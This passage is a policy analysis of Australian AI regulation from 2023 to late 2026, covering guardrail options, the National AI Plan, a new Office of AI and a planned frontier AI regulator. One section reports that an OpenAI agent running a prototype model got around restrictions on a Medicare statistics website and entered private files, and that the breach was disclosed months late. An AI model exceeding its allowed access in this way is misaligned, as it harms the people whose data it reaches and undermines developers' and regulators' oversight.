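Much of the reform on the first four subjects was already under way when the regulators wrote their submission, and they had pointed to it there. Their agreement with the government on these subjects is therefore not evidence that they persuaded it. AGORA's plain-text copy of the government's response does not mention DP-REG, though the copy may omit footnotes and tables.

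The main disagreement was about timing. The government concluded that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". It thought AI might need its own rules because AI systems act at great speed and scale, and some of the harm cannot be reversed. For example, a hospital might use a diagnostic model trained mostly on data from one group of patients. The model might miss disease in other patients for years before anyone noticed, and compensation would not restore their health. A duty to test the model on a representative group before using it might prevent the harm.

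eSafety had made a similar point about its own field in 2023. The government extended it to AI in general. It promised to consult on mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. These might include independent testing before and after release, public reporting on training data, and a designated person responsible for AI safety. Low-risk uses would remain largely unregulated.

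The government did not decide whether to put the guardrails in existing laws or in "a new dedicated legislative framework". It also said it needed to consider specific obligations for frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Companies were developing these models overseas, but Australian businesses could build them into their own products.

The government gave little attention to the regulators' practical problems, though their submission had not asked for money. It listed $75.7 million for AI from the 2023–24 budget: $17 million to help smaller businesses adopt AI, $34.5 million for graduate training, and the rest for the National AI Centre, which supports the AI industry. It also set up a temporary group of experts to advise on the guardrails. Many submissions had recommended a permanent body, which could have given regulators continuing access to technical advice, but the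 government said only that it might consider one in future.

### Three ways to make the guardrails binding

The Australian Government (2024) consulted for four weeks, until 4 October 2024, on a proposals paper for the guardrails. The paper set out three options for making the guardrails law. The government also released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard for businesses to use in the meantime.

Under Option 1, Parliament would add the guardrails to existing laws one at a time. The software's developer might find one testing rule in discrimination law and another in privacy law. Under Option 2, Parliament would pass a framework law that defined high-risk AI and the guardrails once, then amend existing laws to apply them. Existing regulators would still enforce the rules. Under Option 3, Parliament would pass an AI-specific Act that covered the whole economy and applied directly to the developer.

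In its October 2024 submission, DP-REG supported Option 2 and raised three objections to an AI-specific Act.

The first was that AI develops so quickly and unpredictably that an AI-specific law might not keep up. The regulators had made much the same argument for technology-neutral law in 2023. The argument also counts somewhat against Option 2, because a framework law has to define AI too. The broad definitions the regulators asked for would reduce this problem but not remove it.

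They also warned that a standalone AI regulator could duplicate existing rules. It might ask platforms for much the same information that eSafety already collects through its reporting notices. This objection applies mainly to creating a new regulator, since Parliament could pass an AI Act and leave existing agencies to enforce it.

The third objection was that consumers may not know when, how or even whether they can complain to an AI regulator. Someone whose insurance claim fails may not know that software assessed it, but under existing law they can complain about the decision without knowing how the insurer made it. This is a good reason to keep the existing complaints schemes, although Parliament could keep them alongside an AI Act. The schemes are less useful when consumers don't realise they have anything to complain about, the problem CPRC had raised in 2023.

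The regulators' support for Option 2 concerned which laws should contain the duties and who should enforce them. They did not comment on what the guardrails should require. Still, they accepted more AI-specific law than their 2023 submission had suggested. They thought a framework for how AI is "defined and regulated across government" would be useful, and expected existing law to remain important even with guardrails in place.

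### The National AI Plan and the Office of AI

The government did not legislate any of the three options. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it went back to relying mainly on existing law. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the government commits to "update and introduce targeted laws where needed" as harms emerge. This approach was close to the regulators' position in 2023, but harder to reconcile with the government's own conclusion in 2024 that existing laws do too little before harm occurs.

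The government had also announced an AI Safety Institute the month before. Its job is to evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks, according to *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, a release by the responsible ministers, Ayres and Charlton. The institute could supply some of the expertise that regulators lacked, so that each agency would not have to hire its own specialists. But Australian law did not require developers to let the institute test their models.

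In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and ministers Ayres and Charlton used *AI in Australia's interests* to promise a set of Australian Standards for AI that would build on the government's existing expectations for data centres. On 15 July the government opened an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) to design the standards and turn them into law. According to PM&C's *Office of AI*, the office is also meant to "unlock AI training in Australia". The standards are to cover energy and water use at large data centres and copyright protection for Australian creators. The office is also responsible for bringing together AI work from across government, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

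These standards began mainly as conditions on building AI infrastructure in Australia. The government addressed consumer harms separately, in the safety priorities it announced the same month.

In September PM&C used *Getting it right* (2026) to ask for public comments on AI training and large data centres. By then the proposals included some rules on the models themselves. In *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, the consultant Neely (2026) listed requirements for data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for training frontier AI, including incident reporting. Conditions on training in Australia would not necessarily apply to a company that trained its models in the United States and sold access to them in Australia.

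### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that can carry out tasks by itself) broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with statistics on Australia's universal healthcare system. The agent used a prototype model still in training. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), it got around restrictions and entered a section that held private files.

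OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, when it sent a message to a general email address that staff checked once a day. The company apologised for the breach and its slow response. Albanese said the direct effects were minor but that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious.

It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). One likely difficulty is that criminal offences often depend on what a person knew or intended, and an AI agent can break into a website without anyone at the company intending it. Several Australian AI experts still called for the government to prosecute OpenAI. When asked at a November press conference whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law,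 Albanese did not answer directly.

The government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, one of which was to consider options for reforming the criminal law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) described a possible "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company could be guilty if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The government has agreed to consider such an offence but has not committed to creating one. It has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

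A developer's system caused the breach during training, before the company had released it to anyone. Most of the harms in the 2023 submission were different, involving people who misuse AI, such as scammers, or companies that mislead or harm their own users.

### The regulator announced in November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced that the government would legislate safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and create a regulator to enforce them. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) counted six duties. Among other things, companies would have to:

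- let independent evaluators examine their models
- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government rapidly of incidents

White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, also listed continuing disclosures about each company's safety and security framework.

Incidents would include "misaligned behaviour", meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. Such a duty would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach soon after discovering it.

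The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations, and the new regulator could penalise a company that refused to allow them. This would give the institute access to models, which it previously had no legal right to demand. It would also need enough people who can test them. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the plan and how anyone would know they were capable. The government left a similar problem, regulators' skills, largely unaddressed in 2024.

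Albanese called Australia a "first mover". But the government had noted in its interim response that the European Union agreed in December 2023 on dedicated rules for general-purpose AI models, with a new European AI Office to supervise them.

The duties would apply to far fewer companies than the 2024 guardrails. According to The New Indian Express, the government uses the term "frontier AI" for whichever models are the most advanced at the time. The models covered will therefore change as the technology advances, which partly addresses DP-REG's concern that AI law will become out of date. But a company may find it hard to tell when its model becomes a frontier model or stops being one.

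Existing laws would still cover most of the harms DP-REG discussed. If someone makes a "nudify" app with a small, older model, the model's developer would probably have no duties to the new regulator, but eSafety could still act against the app. A retailer that advertises false discounts would still answer to the ACCC, whether or not it used a frontier model to write the advertisement. The 2024 guardrails would have applied to a recruitment company that used software to rank applicants if the government had classed that use as high-risk. The new duties would apply to the company only if it also developed frontier models.

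Neely argues that Australia is getting a series of AI obligations, each with its own timetable, rather than an AI law. That fairly describes what most businesses face. From 10 December 2026, for example, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. If software recommends refusing a loan, the lender must disclose this kind of use even if an employee reviews each recommendation. The rule applies to simple software as well as AI. The government has also released draft bills on privacy and the digital duty of care.

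Neely's description fits frontier developers less well, because they would have duties written specifically for AI and a new regulator to enforce them. This is very close to the "separate regime" that the four regulators wanted the government to consider last.

The government still had no date for introducing the legislation when Albanese announced the plan. Neely reported on 25 November that the government intended to legislate the national AI standards in early 2027. It had promised significant penalties but had not yet set them out.

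Journalists covering the announcement did not report any arrangement for the new regulator to work with the ACCC, the ACMA, eSafety or the OAIC. The new regulator would probably need one. If an AI agent broke into a retailer's database and took customers' details, for example, the agent's developer might have to notify the new regulator, while the retailer might have to notify the OAIC under the Privacy Act. Each agency would then know about only one side of the incident. DP-REG's 2026 memorandum has a procedure for sharing such information, but only among its four members.
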